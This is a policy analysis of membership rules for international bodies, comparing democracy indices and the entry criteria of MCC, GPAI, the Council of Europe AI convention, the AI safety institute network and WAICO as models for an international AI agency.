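MCC has operated since 2004 and gives large grants, which it calls compacts, to poorer countries it judges to be well governed. Each year it draws up a scorecard for every country below an income ceiling, using data from outside bodies on subjects such as corruption, inflation and child health. On most indicators, a country passes if it does better than the median for countries with similar incomes.

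At first a country could do badly on democracy and still pass. Vietnam, a one-party state, met the numerical criteria in the first round because its other marks were good enough, though MCC's board did not select it. Devex reports that MCC added a separate test of democratic rights in fiscal year 2012, with a fixed pass mark instead of a median. MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) contains the final version based on Freedom House scores. A country failed the whole scorecard unless it scored above 17 out of 40 for political rights or above 25 out of 60 for civil liberties.

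The political-rights score mainly covers elections and opposition parties, while the civil-liberties score covers free speech, courts and personal freedom. A government could therefore fail what was roughly a test of regime type and still qualify on something closer to a human-rights condition. The required scores were also low. A country that missed both could have at most 42 points out of 100, so any country with more was certain to pass. Singapore, with 48 points in the 2025 edition, would have passed if it had been poor enough to apply.

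MCC replaced this hurdle in October 2025. The table compares the old rules with those in MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

| Requirement | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy or freedom | Above 17/40 for political rights or above 25/60 for civil liberties, both from Freedom House | Above 25/60 for "Personal Freedom", which comes from the World Bank |
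| Corruption | Above the income group's median | Above the income group's median, or above 17/40 for "Government Accountability" |
| Whole scorecard | At least 10 of 20 indicators, with one in each of three categories | At least 11 of 22 indicators |

The World Bank figure is its Voice and Accountability score, which runs from about −2.5 to 2.5. The scorecard guide from MCC (2025) gives the formula that converts it to the old scale:

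Personal Freedom = 16.16 × Voice and Accountability + 37.24

A country therefore needs a World Bank score above roughly −0.76. The scores for fiscal year 2026 describe 2023, so a coup in 2025 would not have affected them. Freedom House still has some influence on the scores. The Center for Global Development's *A Quick Look at MCC's New Scorecards* explains that the World Bank combines many sources, including the Freedom House measures of political rights and civil liberties that MCC had dropped.

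A fixed pass mark is harder for poor countries to reach. Charles Kenny calculates in a Center for Global Development paper, *The Millennium Challenge Corporation’s New Country Scorecards Discriminate Against Development Impact*, that 46 per cent of countries in the poorest group passed the Personal Freedom test, compared with 76 per cent in the richest. An AI agency that used the same mark for everyone would probably also exclude poor countries more often than rich ones.

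Passing the scorecard does not guarantee a grant either. In the first round the board selected Georgia and Mozambique, which had failed the numerical criteria, and passed over four countries that had met them. Under the 2026 rules the board also considers security, foreign policy and the chance to advance "America First priorities". In December 2025 MCC selected Ecuador to develop a compact. Kenny lists it among nine countries that passed the new scorecard but would have failed the old corruption hurdle. A published threshold limits what officials can do in a given year, but the same government can change it the next year.

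### The Summit for Democracy

The first summit took place online on 9 and 10 December 2021. Feldstein (2021), in *Who's In and Who's Out From Biden's Democracy Summit*, sorted the 111 invited countries by their Freedom House status.

| Freedom House status | Invitees | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 77 | 69% | Brazil, Poland, Taiwan |
| Partly Free | 31 | 28% | India, Pakistan, Ukraine |
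| Not Free | 3 | 3% | Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Iraq |

Feldstein thought eight of the invitations troubling because the countries scored so low. The eight countries were the three that Freedom House rated Not Free, together with Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan, Serbia and Zambia. Four more, Brazil, India, the Philippines and Poland, were becoming less democratic.

Critics also noted that Hungary, with 69 points out of 100, was not invited, while countries with lower scores were. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, pointed to Ukraine with 60, the Philippines with 56 and Pakistan with 37, and called the result a flagrant double standard.

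The White House had not explained its choices, so Feldstein inferred the reasons. Iraq was probably invited because the organisers did not want Israel to be the only country from the Middle East. Pakistan was a useful partner against terrorism, the Philippines against China, and Ukraine against Russia. Biden may have left out Hungary and Turkey because an invitation could have helped their leaders win re-election. Unlike the other reasons, this one has something to do with democracy, but nobody outside the administration could check whether it was the real reason.

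The lack of a rule made it easier to include Taiwan. According to The Bulwark's *Summit for Democracy*, the list referred to "countries and/or governments", which let the United States invite Taiwan without recognising it as a state. An AI agency could use the same wording.

The second summit, in 2023, brought similar difficulties. Axios' *Who's in and who's out at Biden's democracy summit* (2023) reports that the White House considered withdrawing its invitation to Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, while he was pushing through changes to the courts. Netanyahu paused the legislation and spoke at the summit. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, also spoke, a week after a court sentenced the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi to two years in prison.

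A strict rule would have had drawbacks too. If Biden had invited only countries that Freedom House rated Free, he would have excluded 34 of the 111, including India and Ukraine. Inviting a country with doubtful democratic credentials did little harm, because the guests gave speeches and made voluntary pledges. They received no vote on binding rules and no access to anyone's technology.

### How the indices produce their scores

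Freedom House grades 195 countries and 13 territories. Its analysts answer 10 questions about political rights and 15 about civil liberties, scoring each from zero to four points. One question asks whether voters chose the national legislature in free and fair elections. Another asks whether people can discuss politics without fear of surveillance or punishment. Outside advisers then check the work. The published scores represent a consensus among analysts, advisers and staff, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026).

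Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives the United States 81 points out of 100, with 32 for political rights and 49 for civil liberties. A country's status depends on the combination of the two scores, though in practice it usually needs about 70 points in total to count as Free.

The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company owned by the publisher of The Economist, scores countries on 60 questions in five groups: elections, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. Its analysts answer most questions with 0, 0.5 or 1, and use opinion polls for some. They convert each group to a scale from 0 to 10, subtract points for certain basic failures, such as unfair national elections, and average the five results. According to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025*, a country above 8 is a "full democracy",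 one between 6 and 8 a "flawed democracy", one between 4 and 6 a "hybrid regime", and one below 4 "authoritarian".

V-Dem, a Swedish research project, asks thousands of outside experts to answer detailed questions about countries they know. It aims for at least five experts on each question. Experts who agree about the facts may still choose different answers, because one may call an election "mostly fair" when another would call it "somewhat fair".

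V-Dem reconciles its experts' differing ratings with a statistical model similar to those that examiners use to grade tests. The model estimates the true level of, say, judicial independence, along with how strict each expert is and how reliably their answers follow the pattern in the other experts' answers. It gives less weight to erratic experts than to consistent ones. Some experts rate several countries, and many also rate short descriptions of imaginary ones, which helps to put all the ratings on a common scale. The model produces a best estimate with a range of uncertainty.

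V-Dem then combines these estimates into indices. Its 0-to-1 electoral democracy index has five components: clean elections, freedom of association, freedom of expression, elected officials and the right to vote. The first three have a weight of one quarter each and the other two one eighth each. The formula is:

Index = ½ × (weighted average of the components) + ½ × (product of the components)

Suppose a country scores 1 on everything except clean elections, where it scores 0.2. The weighted average is 0.8 and the product is 0.2, so the index is 0.5, midway between them. Multiplying the scores limits how far good marks elsewhere can make up for rigged elections. The EIU's average across five groups lets them make up for much more.

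V-Dem also puts every country into one of four classes.

| Class | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No real multiparty elections for the chief executive or the legislature |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but without enough fairness or freedom to count as a democracy |
| Electoral democracy | Sufficiently free and fair multiparty elections, and more than 0.5 on the electoral democracy index |
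| Liberal democracy | The same, plus access to justice, predictable law enforcement, and courts and a legislature that restrain the government |

### Twelve states and three cut-offs

The next table applies one plausible cut-off from each index to twelve states that matter for AI as developers, chip suppliers, investors or large markets. A state passes if Freedom House rates it Free, if V-Dem puts it in either class of democracy, or if the EIU gives it more than 6. The Freedom House and V-Dem columns use the 2026 editions, which describe 2025, and the EIU column uses 2024 scores.

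| State | Freedom House | V-Dem | EIU | Cut-offs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Free | Democracy | 9.00 | 3 |
| Taiwan | Free | Democracy | 8.78 | 3 |
| Japan | Free | Democracy | 8.48 | 3 |
| United States | Free | Democracy | 7.85 | 3 |
| Israel | Free | Democracy | 7.80 | 3 |
| South Korea | Free | Democracy | 7.75 | 3 |
| Brazil | Free | Democracy | 6.49 | 3 |
| India | Partly Free | Autocracy | 7.29 | 1 |
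| Singapore | Partly Free | Autocracy | 6.18 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | Not Free | Autocracy | 3.07 | 0 |
| China | Not Free | Autocracy | 2.11 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | Not Free | Autocracy | 2.08 | 0 |

The same seven states would qualify under Freedom House's and V-Dem's scores. Using the EIU's scores would add India and Singapore. All three sets of scores would exclude China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, regardless of how that affected the agency's coverage of AI development.

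India is the hardest case. V-Dem has classed it as an electoral autocracy since 2017 and now ranks it 105th of 179 countries for liberal democracy, as the Indian news outlet Madhyamam reports. The EIU scores India above Brazil, partly because it gives India high marks for its elections, which offset lower marks for civil liberties. Singapore also benefits from the EIU's method, which includes questions about how well the government functions. The founders of an AI agency could therefore use the EIU's index to admit India or V-Dem's to exclude it, and claim in either case that they were only following the scores.

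Changing the cut-off has even larger effects than changing the index. If the founders required an EIU score above 8, only Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands would remain. The United States has been below that level since 2016 and fell to 7.65 in the 2025 index, according to the Pew Research Center. MCC's old Freedom House threshold would admit both India and Singapore. Reasonable rules could therefore admit anywhere from three to nine of the twelve states.

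Indonesia shows why some organisations prefer not to use scores. The Indian news site The Wire reports that V-Dem now counts the country among the autocracies. The OECD has praised Indonesia as a large democracy, and because it has no numerical test, it can continue the membership talks without explaining why its description differs from V-Dem's.

### Can experts measure democracy fairly?

In 2023 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned whether the world had become less democratic. Expert-based indices showed a decline over the previous decade. Little and Meng collected facts that require less judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists governments imprison or kill. These showed little or no global decline. One possible explanation, they suggested, was that experts had begun to grade more harshly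 after reading so much about democratic decline.

Researchers from V-Dem replied that today's leaders often weaken democracy in ways that such counts miss. A president can have friendly businessmen buy the main television stations, or fill the courts with loyalists, and still hold elections on time. Deciding what counts as a term-limit violation takes some judgment too. The researchers also looked for evidence in their own data that experts had become systematically harsher, and found little.

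V-Dem has the better argument about what to measure, because a test limited to easily counted facts would miss much of what makes an election unfair. However, its statistical model cannot fully rule out bias. The model can correct for one expert who is always stricter than another, but if all the experts became stricter at the same time, it could not easily distinguish that change from a real decline in democracy.

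Such a shift would matter more for a membership test than for most research. The order of countries would stay the same, with India still below Brazil, but a fixed cut-off depends on each country's score. A country could fall from 0.52 to 0.49 and lose its membership without having changed its conduct.

Governments with poor scores also object. When Freedom House downgraded India to Partly Free in 2021, India's information ministry called the report "misleading, incorrect and misplaced". The next year, two economists who advised Modi complained that a few unnamed experts could determine a country's score. They wanted India to press the World Bank for more openness, because the Bank's governance indicators draw on these indices and can influence credit ratings. MCC now relies on one of those indicators.

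The complaint about anonymity has some merit, since a government that lost access to powerful AI models would want to know who had judged it. But V-Dem withholds names partly to protect experts who live under repressive governments. An agency could ask V-Dem to publish the anonymous answers and the reasons for large changes in a score, so that governments could challenge the score without learning who the experts were.

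Days before the 2021 summit, China's government published a white paper that described its own system as a democracy and argued that a country's people, not a few outsiders, should judge whether it is democratic. This is the sovereignty argument again, and it applies to any index compiled by outsiders, however good.

Funding is another natural source of suspicion. Freedom House has historically taken money from the American government, though Trump cut it sharply, as L'Orient Today notes. Its scores for the United States give little support to the suspicion that it favours Washington. It lowered the American score below 90 in 2016, when it still depended heavily on federal grants. Freedom House says the 2026 score of 81 is the lowest since it began publishing scores out of 100 in 2002. V-Dem gets most of its money from research funders and public bodies, many of them Swedish or European,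 while the EIU sells analysis to companies and governments. Neither has an obvious reason to favour Washington. However, all three are western organisations, and founders from other regions might want a say in choosing the index.

Political pressure on the people who produce the scores is probably a greater danger. MCC once used the World Bank's Doing Business report, which ranked countries by how easy it was to run a company. The Bank ended the report in 2021 after an investigation found that staff had altered data to improve China's position. That ranking affected investment and national pride. Scores that determined access to frontier AI would attract more pressure, and a research institute in Gothenburg is less able to resist it than the World Bank.

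### Countries close to the line

A small scoring error would not change how Norway or North Korea is classified. The EIU (2026) finds that the countries in the top and bottom quarters of its index are extremely stable. Countries in the middle often change category. In V-Dem's 2026 edition alone, Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Zambia dropped from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy, while Guyana, Mongolia and Nigeria moved the other way. Democracy Without Borders, which lists these changes, also reports V-Dem's warning that classifications are less certain near a threshold.

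An AI agency with a cut-off at 0.5 would have had to remove three members in a single spring, and three other countries would have become eligible. Frequent changes in membership would be disruptive, especially if the agency had already shared model weights.

Separate marks for entry and removal would prevent much of this. The agency might require a score of 0.55 for admission and remove a member only if it stayed below 0.45 for three years. It could also use V-Dem's range of uncertainty and refuse an applicant only when the whole range lay below the mark. Giving applicants the benefit of the doubt is sensible for a body that mainly runs inspections. The founders of a body that shares dangerous models might prefer to admit a country only if the whole range lay above the mark. Requiring a pass on two of the three indices would reduce dependence on any one team of experts. In the example above,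 that rule would exclude India and Singapore.

All of these rules would respond slowly to sudden events. V-Dem's 2026 edition appeared in March and describes the previous year, so a government that cancelled an election in April could keep a passing score for almost a year. The agency would also need an emergency procedure that relies on its members' judgment. MCC, for example, ended its compacts with Madagascar in 2009 and Mali in 2012 after coups, without waiting for new scores.

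### When a founder fails the test

V-Dem's 2026 report classes the United States as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one, for the first time in 50 years. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* explains that V-Dem still considers American elections free and fair, but that the administration has severely weakened the checks on presidential power. The United States would therefore qualify for membership only if the founders admit electoral democracies as well as liberal ones.

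The United States could change class again. The V-Dem Institute reassesses American elections only in the years they take place, so the 2026 edition contains no new assessment of them. V-Dem's director, Staffan Lindberg, said the score would fall further if the November 2026 midterm elections went badly. The next edition will be the first to cover them.

MCC has never faced this problem, because the American government sets the eligibility test but is not subject to it. The government can also stop paying a country that no longer qualifies. An AI agency would have much less leverage over a founder that owned the leading models, supplied much of the computing power and paid a large share of the budget. If the other members tried to take away that founder's vote, it could leave and withdraw its models, computing power and funding.

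The founders could exempt themselves from later tests, as the OECD's original members in effect did. They would then ask India or Singapore to meet a standard that the United States no longer had to meet. Alternatively, they could require only free multiparty elections and treat weaker courts or a weaker legislature as grounds for a review. The United States still meets that requirement, so it would remain a member for now. If V-Dem later judged that American elections were no longer free, the other governments would have to choose between following their published rule and keeping the country that develops most of the world's frontier AI.

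## AI bodies that ask for shared values: GPAI and the Council of Europe convention

Two existing AI agreements ask governments to share certain values rather than meet a democracy score. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is a forum where governments and experts compare AI policies. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI. Neither involves inspecting data centres or sharing models, so members risk little by admitting the wrong country.

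### GPAI's entry conditions

GPAI began in 2020 with fifteen members, including India and Singapore, and merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists three conditions that new members must "meet and sustain". A country must adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI, a non-binding set of principles from 2019. It must demonstrate "a proactive role in advancing responsible AI, grounded in human rights", at home and abroad. It must also be able to nominate experts who know enough about AI to contribute.

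Before the merger, GPAI used similar criteria but a different procedure.

| | Before the merger | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Endorse the values in the OECD Recommendation, or GPAI's own version of the principles | Adhere to the OECD Recommendation |
| Expertise | Level of AI expertise in the region | Capacity to nominate experts |
| Assessment | A steering committee used a letter of intent and "selected reference metrics", then made a recommendation | Members receive the country's application form as submitted |
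| Decision | Two-thirds majority of the Council | Consensus of all members |
| Cost | Mainly voluntary contributions | €20,000 a year |

A single government can now block an applicant, which used to take more than a third of the Council. Under the earlier procedure, a committee also had to check each applicant against some kind of evidence, though GPAI didn't tell applicants which metrics it used. Now each member can read the form and decide for its own reasons.

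### Saudi Arabia's admission

GPAI has 46 member countries, plus the EU. In recent editions, V-Dem has classed at least six of them as autocracies: Hungary, India, Saudi Arabia, Serbia, Singapore and Turkey. Most of these countries did not join under the current conditions, so their membership is little evidence of how those conditions work. India and Singapore were founders, Serbia joined under the old procedure, and Hungary and Turkey got places because the merger included every OECD member.

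Saudi Arabia is a better test because it joined after the merger. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) reported its entry on 21 February, and the OECD confirms that Saudi Arabia and Malta joined that month. Saudi officials attended their first plenary meeting as members in June, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Participates in GPAI Paris Meeting for First Time as Member* (2026).

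Saudi Arabia is a monarchy that holds no national elections, and the EIU's democracy index puts it slightly below China. In 2022 a Saudi court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student, to 34 years in prison over Twitter posts, though judges later shortened the sentence. The human-rights condition did not keep Saudi Arabia out, and no existing member used its veto.

Adhering to the Recommendation is not very demanding either. The OECD notes that its principles were the basis for the AI principles that G20 leaders endorsed in June 2019. The G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, and its version keeps the line that those who build and use AI should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". China has thus already endorsed much of what GPAI asks applicants to accept.

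In practice, governments only have to sign up to GPAI's values condition, so it doesn't screen them. Members do the screening through their veto, which they can use for any reason. When the United States joined in 2020, its chief technology officer, Michael Kratsios, presented the group as a democratic counterweight to China. If China applied, the United States or India would probably block it, although Saudi Arabia's record on elections is no better. Whatever reason they gave, they would be judging China on its geopolitical alignment.

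GPAI's loose condition is unlikely to help critics of member governments as the Helsinki accords did. Governments gave up little by signing the accords, and their critics were able to use the promise years later. But the Moscow monitors had foreign governments willing to raise their cases at review conferences. GPAI meetings are about AI policy, and Saudi courts have jailed the founders of the country's best-known independent human-rights group. For the condition to have any effect of its own, GPAI would have to specify conduct that violates it, such as imprisoning people for what an automated system found in their posts.

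### Who may join the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its preamble refers to cooperation with other states "that share the same values" (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe applied this idea mainly when choosing who could help write the convention. According to its explanatory report, it invited interested non-European states "sharing the values and aims" of the organisation, and eleven took part, including Japan, Mexico and the United States.

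All eleven may sign without further approval, as may the EU and every Council of Europe member. One of the eleven is the Holy See. Its head, the pope, is also the absolute monarch of Vatican City, so a government can evidently count as sharing the values without holding elections.

Any other country has to wait until the convention is in force and then obtain an invitation. According to a Council of Europe guide (2025), the applicant normally writes to the Secretary General, whose staff consult all the organisation's members and any outside states that have joined the convention. The parties must agree unanimously, and the Committee of Ministers, where member governments sit, must approve the invitation by a two-thirds majority. The country then has five years to accept.

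These rules favour Council of Europe members and states that helped write the convention. Azerbaijan, which Freedom House rates Not Free, can sign at any time because it is a member. South Korea is a democracy, but it is not a member and did not help write the text, so it would need the consent of every party to join.

The convention also provides a limited check after a state joins. The Council of Europe can expel a member for seriously violating human rights or the rule of law, and it expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. If it expels a state that is party to the convention, the other parties may restrict that state's participation in their meetings. They may do the same to a party outside the Council if the Committee of Ministers breaks off relations with it on similar grounds. As under the rule ICAO adopted to deal with Franco's Spain, a political body makes the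 judgement and the specialised body acts on it.

### Duties and exemptions

A state that joins must ensure that AI use is consistent with its existing human-rights obligations, and must try to prevent anyone from using AI to undermine elections, courts or the separation of powers. People significantly affected by an AI system must be able to get enough information to contest a decision, and must be able to complain to an authority. The state must also assess the risks of AI systems, consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights, and set up independent oversight. It must report on its progress within two years of joining and periodically after that.

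A one-party state could hardly accept the article on democratic institutions in good faith. But the convention creates no new human rights, and many of its duties let governments choose how to fulfil them. It also has no court, and the parties meet to discuss implementation and settle disputes by negotiation. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported commentators' complaints that the convention lacked enforcement and created loopholes.

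Under the most important exemption, a government need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, though these activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The explanatory report adds that ordinary police work remains covered as long as national security is not at stake. The government initially decides whether national security is at stake, and governments that spy on their opponents usually describe them as a threat to the state.

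The exemption weakens the case for asking China to limit surveillance as a condition of entry to another AI body. Democracies wrote this treaty largely for themselves and still did not agree to apply it to their intelligence agencies. The position of Council of Europe members differs somewhat from China's, however, because they are subject to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2021 that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the rights to privacy and free expression. No comparable court can hear a case against China or the United States.

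Under the convention, a government must address the risks that private AI systems pose to human rights. It can either apply the convention's main duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary, according to the explanatory report. Each government has to declare its choice. Norway chose to apply the duties, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures.

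The convention also leaves out national defence, and it exempts research on unreleased systems unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights or democracy. A company could therefore train a model capable of designing a pathogen, and the convention would not apply until the company released it. This makes the convention a poor substitute for an agreement on frontier AI, even among countries that share the same values.

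### Signatures and ratifications

Albania became the 21st signatory to the convention on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in its treaty database, shows only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

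At the end of June 2026, nearly 22 months after the signing ceremony, the convention was still four ratifications short of entering into force. Until it does, countries such as South Korea cannot be invited to join and the duty to report does not begin, so signing has so far committed governments to very little. Five of the eleven non-member states that helped write the text have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Georgia signed on the first day, and its government has since jailed leading opposition politicians.

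### China at Bletchley Park

Britain took a different approach to membership when it hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited China. In a letter quoted in City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*, his predecessor Liz Truss asked him to withdraw the invitation. Truss objected that the Chinese state had used technology to oppress millions of people and saw AI as "a means of state control". She also thought nobody could reasonably expect China to keep an agreement.

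Sunak defended inviting China to the AI Safety Summit. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he argued that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. China attended and signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 27 other countries and the EU. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that those who had opposed the invitation or thought agreement impossible were wrong.

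He was right that China would sign, but the declaration was a statement about risks, with no inspections or limits on development. It required almost nothing of Beijing, so we can infer little from the signature about whether China would accept a demanding agreement, or keep one. Truss's complaint about oppression would apply even if China kept every promise, but it is a weaker reason to refuse a conversation about risks than to refuse access to models.

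China could help describe the dangers of AI at the summit, but Edelman Global Advisory's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a consultancy briefing, reports that the hosts shut China out of the second day's talks on national security. China also had no part in the plan, announced by Sunak, for "like-minded governments" and AI companies to work together to test models before release.

The open part of the summit has had lasting results. Every country at the summit agreed to nominate experts for a report on the science of AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. China signed the final statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, while Britain and the United States refused. Agreement on a broad text evidently depends on more than whether governments are democratic.

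### The network of safety institutes

The plan for joint testing became a network of government institutes that study and evaluate AI models. Governments committed to it at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* notes that China was not among them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) records the launch in San Francisco that November, with ten members: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. Some Chinese experts joined meetings there, but China was not a formal member.

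The selection of members seems to reflect alignment with the United States and an interest in technical work more than regime type. Most members are US allies or close partners. Singapore is a member although V-Dem classes it as an autocracy, while Brazil, a democracy, is not.

Researchers and commentators disagreed about leaving China out. In *Can't leave China out of AI*, an opinion piece in the state-owned China Daily, Li and Li (2024) argued that China's role in developing AI entitled it to help set global norms. IAPS, an American think tank, recognised China's importance in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, but expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant to include it. IAPS suggested admitting particular Chinese researchers, university centres or technical organisations as observers or associates.

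China might not have wanted to apply anyway. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* pointed out that joining a network led by Britain and the United States would fit poorly with China's own ambitions to lead. China would also be embarrassed if it set up an institute on a Western model and was then turned away.

In February 2025 China launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which links several existing institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the association's main function was to represent China in international discussions and that it did not appear set up to test frontier models independently. On that evidence, a purely technical membership condition could also have kept it out of the network. But China could meet such a condition by giving the association staff and access to models, without changing how it governs.

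So far, the network has mostly worked on how to measure AI systems. In one joint exercise, described in the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of evaluation, with Britain as coordinator.

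Its first best-practice guide, NAAIMES (2026), came out in July and is meant for outside organisations that test models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guide's advice to testers, who should decide what they want to learn before choosing a benchmark, use comparable settings and scoring, make a serious effort to draw out what a model can do, and keep logs that help them find errors. The guide is useful, but it does not oblige any company to submit a model for testing or any government to act on the result.

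Excluding China can keep Chinese developers from seeing material that members share privately, but not the published methods, since anyone can download the guide. In a companion piece, Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards. Members could keep that material to themselves and still admit Chinese evaluators as observers to the sessions on methods. If both sides measured dangerous capabilities in the same way, they could at least compare their results.

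## AI blocs without a democracy test: WAICO and Pax Silica

China and the United States have each formed a large AI coalition of governments, and neither requires its members to be democracies. China's coalition, WAICO, has a founding treaty and a headquarters in Shanghai. The American one, Pax Silica, is a looser grouping meant to secure the chips, minerals and energy that AI depends on.

### What WAICO asks of its members

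China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Article 10 opens membership to all states. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, found no criteria for applicants in it. They need only the approval of the Council, WAICO's decision-making body. Even the IAEA must consider whether an applicant will respect the UN Charter. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO itself follows the Charter's purposes, but this gives members no test to apply to newcomers.

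Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to make AI available to everyone, to expand cooperation without discrimination, to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and to address its risks together. Article 3 confines WAICO to civilian AI and lists its tasks, which are to match countries that need AI systems with suppliers, help members build their skills, coordinate technical standards and governance rules, encourage open-source development and support work at the UN. None of these tasks involves testing models, collecting reports on training runs or sending inspectors.

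WAICO therefore has no technical safety condition either, so people who want an AI agency based on safety commitments alone can't cite it as a precedent. ICAO admits almost any government but then expects it to follow detailed standards, whereas a WAICO member takes on little beyond an annual contribution. The agreement is evidence that China will sign a treaty on AI, but not that it would open a data centre to foreign inspectors.

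China has no formal veto. The Council tries to reach consensus and, if it fails, decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. In an organisation of 38 states, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of those could pass a decision. China may still have considerable informal influence as the founder, the host and the member with by far the most advanced AI industry. The agreement also allows companies and individuals to contribute money if the Council approves, so Chinese developers could help pay for the organisation's programmes.

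The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that WAICO could start work with three members, two of which would form a quorum and could run it as a bilateral arrangement. China became the first to ratify in November 2026, according to Cao and Sun's (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

### Who has joined

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

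Few of WAICO's members are democracies. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists 37 members. V-Dem's recent editions class about five of these as democracies: Brazil, Lesotho, Senegal, South Africa and Kenya, which is close to the dividing line. Indonesia and Zambia would have made it seven a few years ago. V-Dem does not rate Dominica, which holds competitive elections, or Brunei, an absolute monarchy.

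The absence of an entry test doesn't by itself explain why so few rich democracies have joined WAICO, since nothing in the agreement keeps them out. WAICO mainly offers training and access to technology, which rich countries hardly need from it, and most rich democracies are American allies. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population figure looks high, since the true share is nearer two-fifths, and China accounts for more than 40 per cent of the members' combined population.

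Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, three of the 37, also belong to GPAI, whose members are supposed to ground their AI policies in human rights. V-Dem classes Brazil and Senegal as democracies and Serbia as an autocracy. Kenya was a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes, and Georgia has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. These governments evidently see no conflict between endorsing a Western statement of values and joining a Chinese organisation that doesn't require one. Neither side has yet asked them to do anything that would make the two incompatible.

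### Fifteen AI bodies compared

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to place WAICO among other AI bodies. They read the public documents of fifteen institutions and agreements and recorded how each one admits members. They also graded how much each document emphasises certain themes, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the grades into one score:

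Orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A body scores positive if it leans towards national sovereignty and economic development, and negative if it leans towards rights and safety.

| Entry rule | Bodies and their orientation scores |
|---|---|
| Open to all states | WAICO (+2.0), China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative (+1.5), UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics (+1.0), the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue (0) |
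| Shared values | GPAI (−1.0), the network of AI safety institutes (−1.0), the G7's Hiroshima Process (−1.5), the Council of Europe convention (−1.5) |
| Selected group | The BRICS statement on AI (+2.0), the Seoul summit (−0.5), the Bletchley summit (−1.0) |
| Region | The African Union's AI strategy (+1.5), the ASEAN guide (0), the EU AI Act (−2.0) |
| Capability | The OECD AI Principles (−1.0) |

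All four bodies with a values test lean towards rights and safety. Only WAICO and the Chinese initiative that preceded it both open membership to every state and strongly emphasise sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues conclude that no established multilateral body had held this position before WAICO.

The formula adds three themes and subtracts two, so a body that gave full weight to all five would score +1 and appear to favour sovereignty and development. The conclusion also depends on leaving out the ITU, which has universal membership and works to narrow the digital divide. Guey and colleagues reply that the ITU is a technical agency rather than a general organisation for AI. That distinction is fair, but it makes the vacant position much narrower than it first appears.

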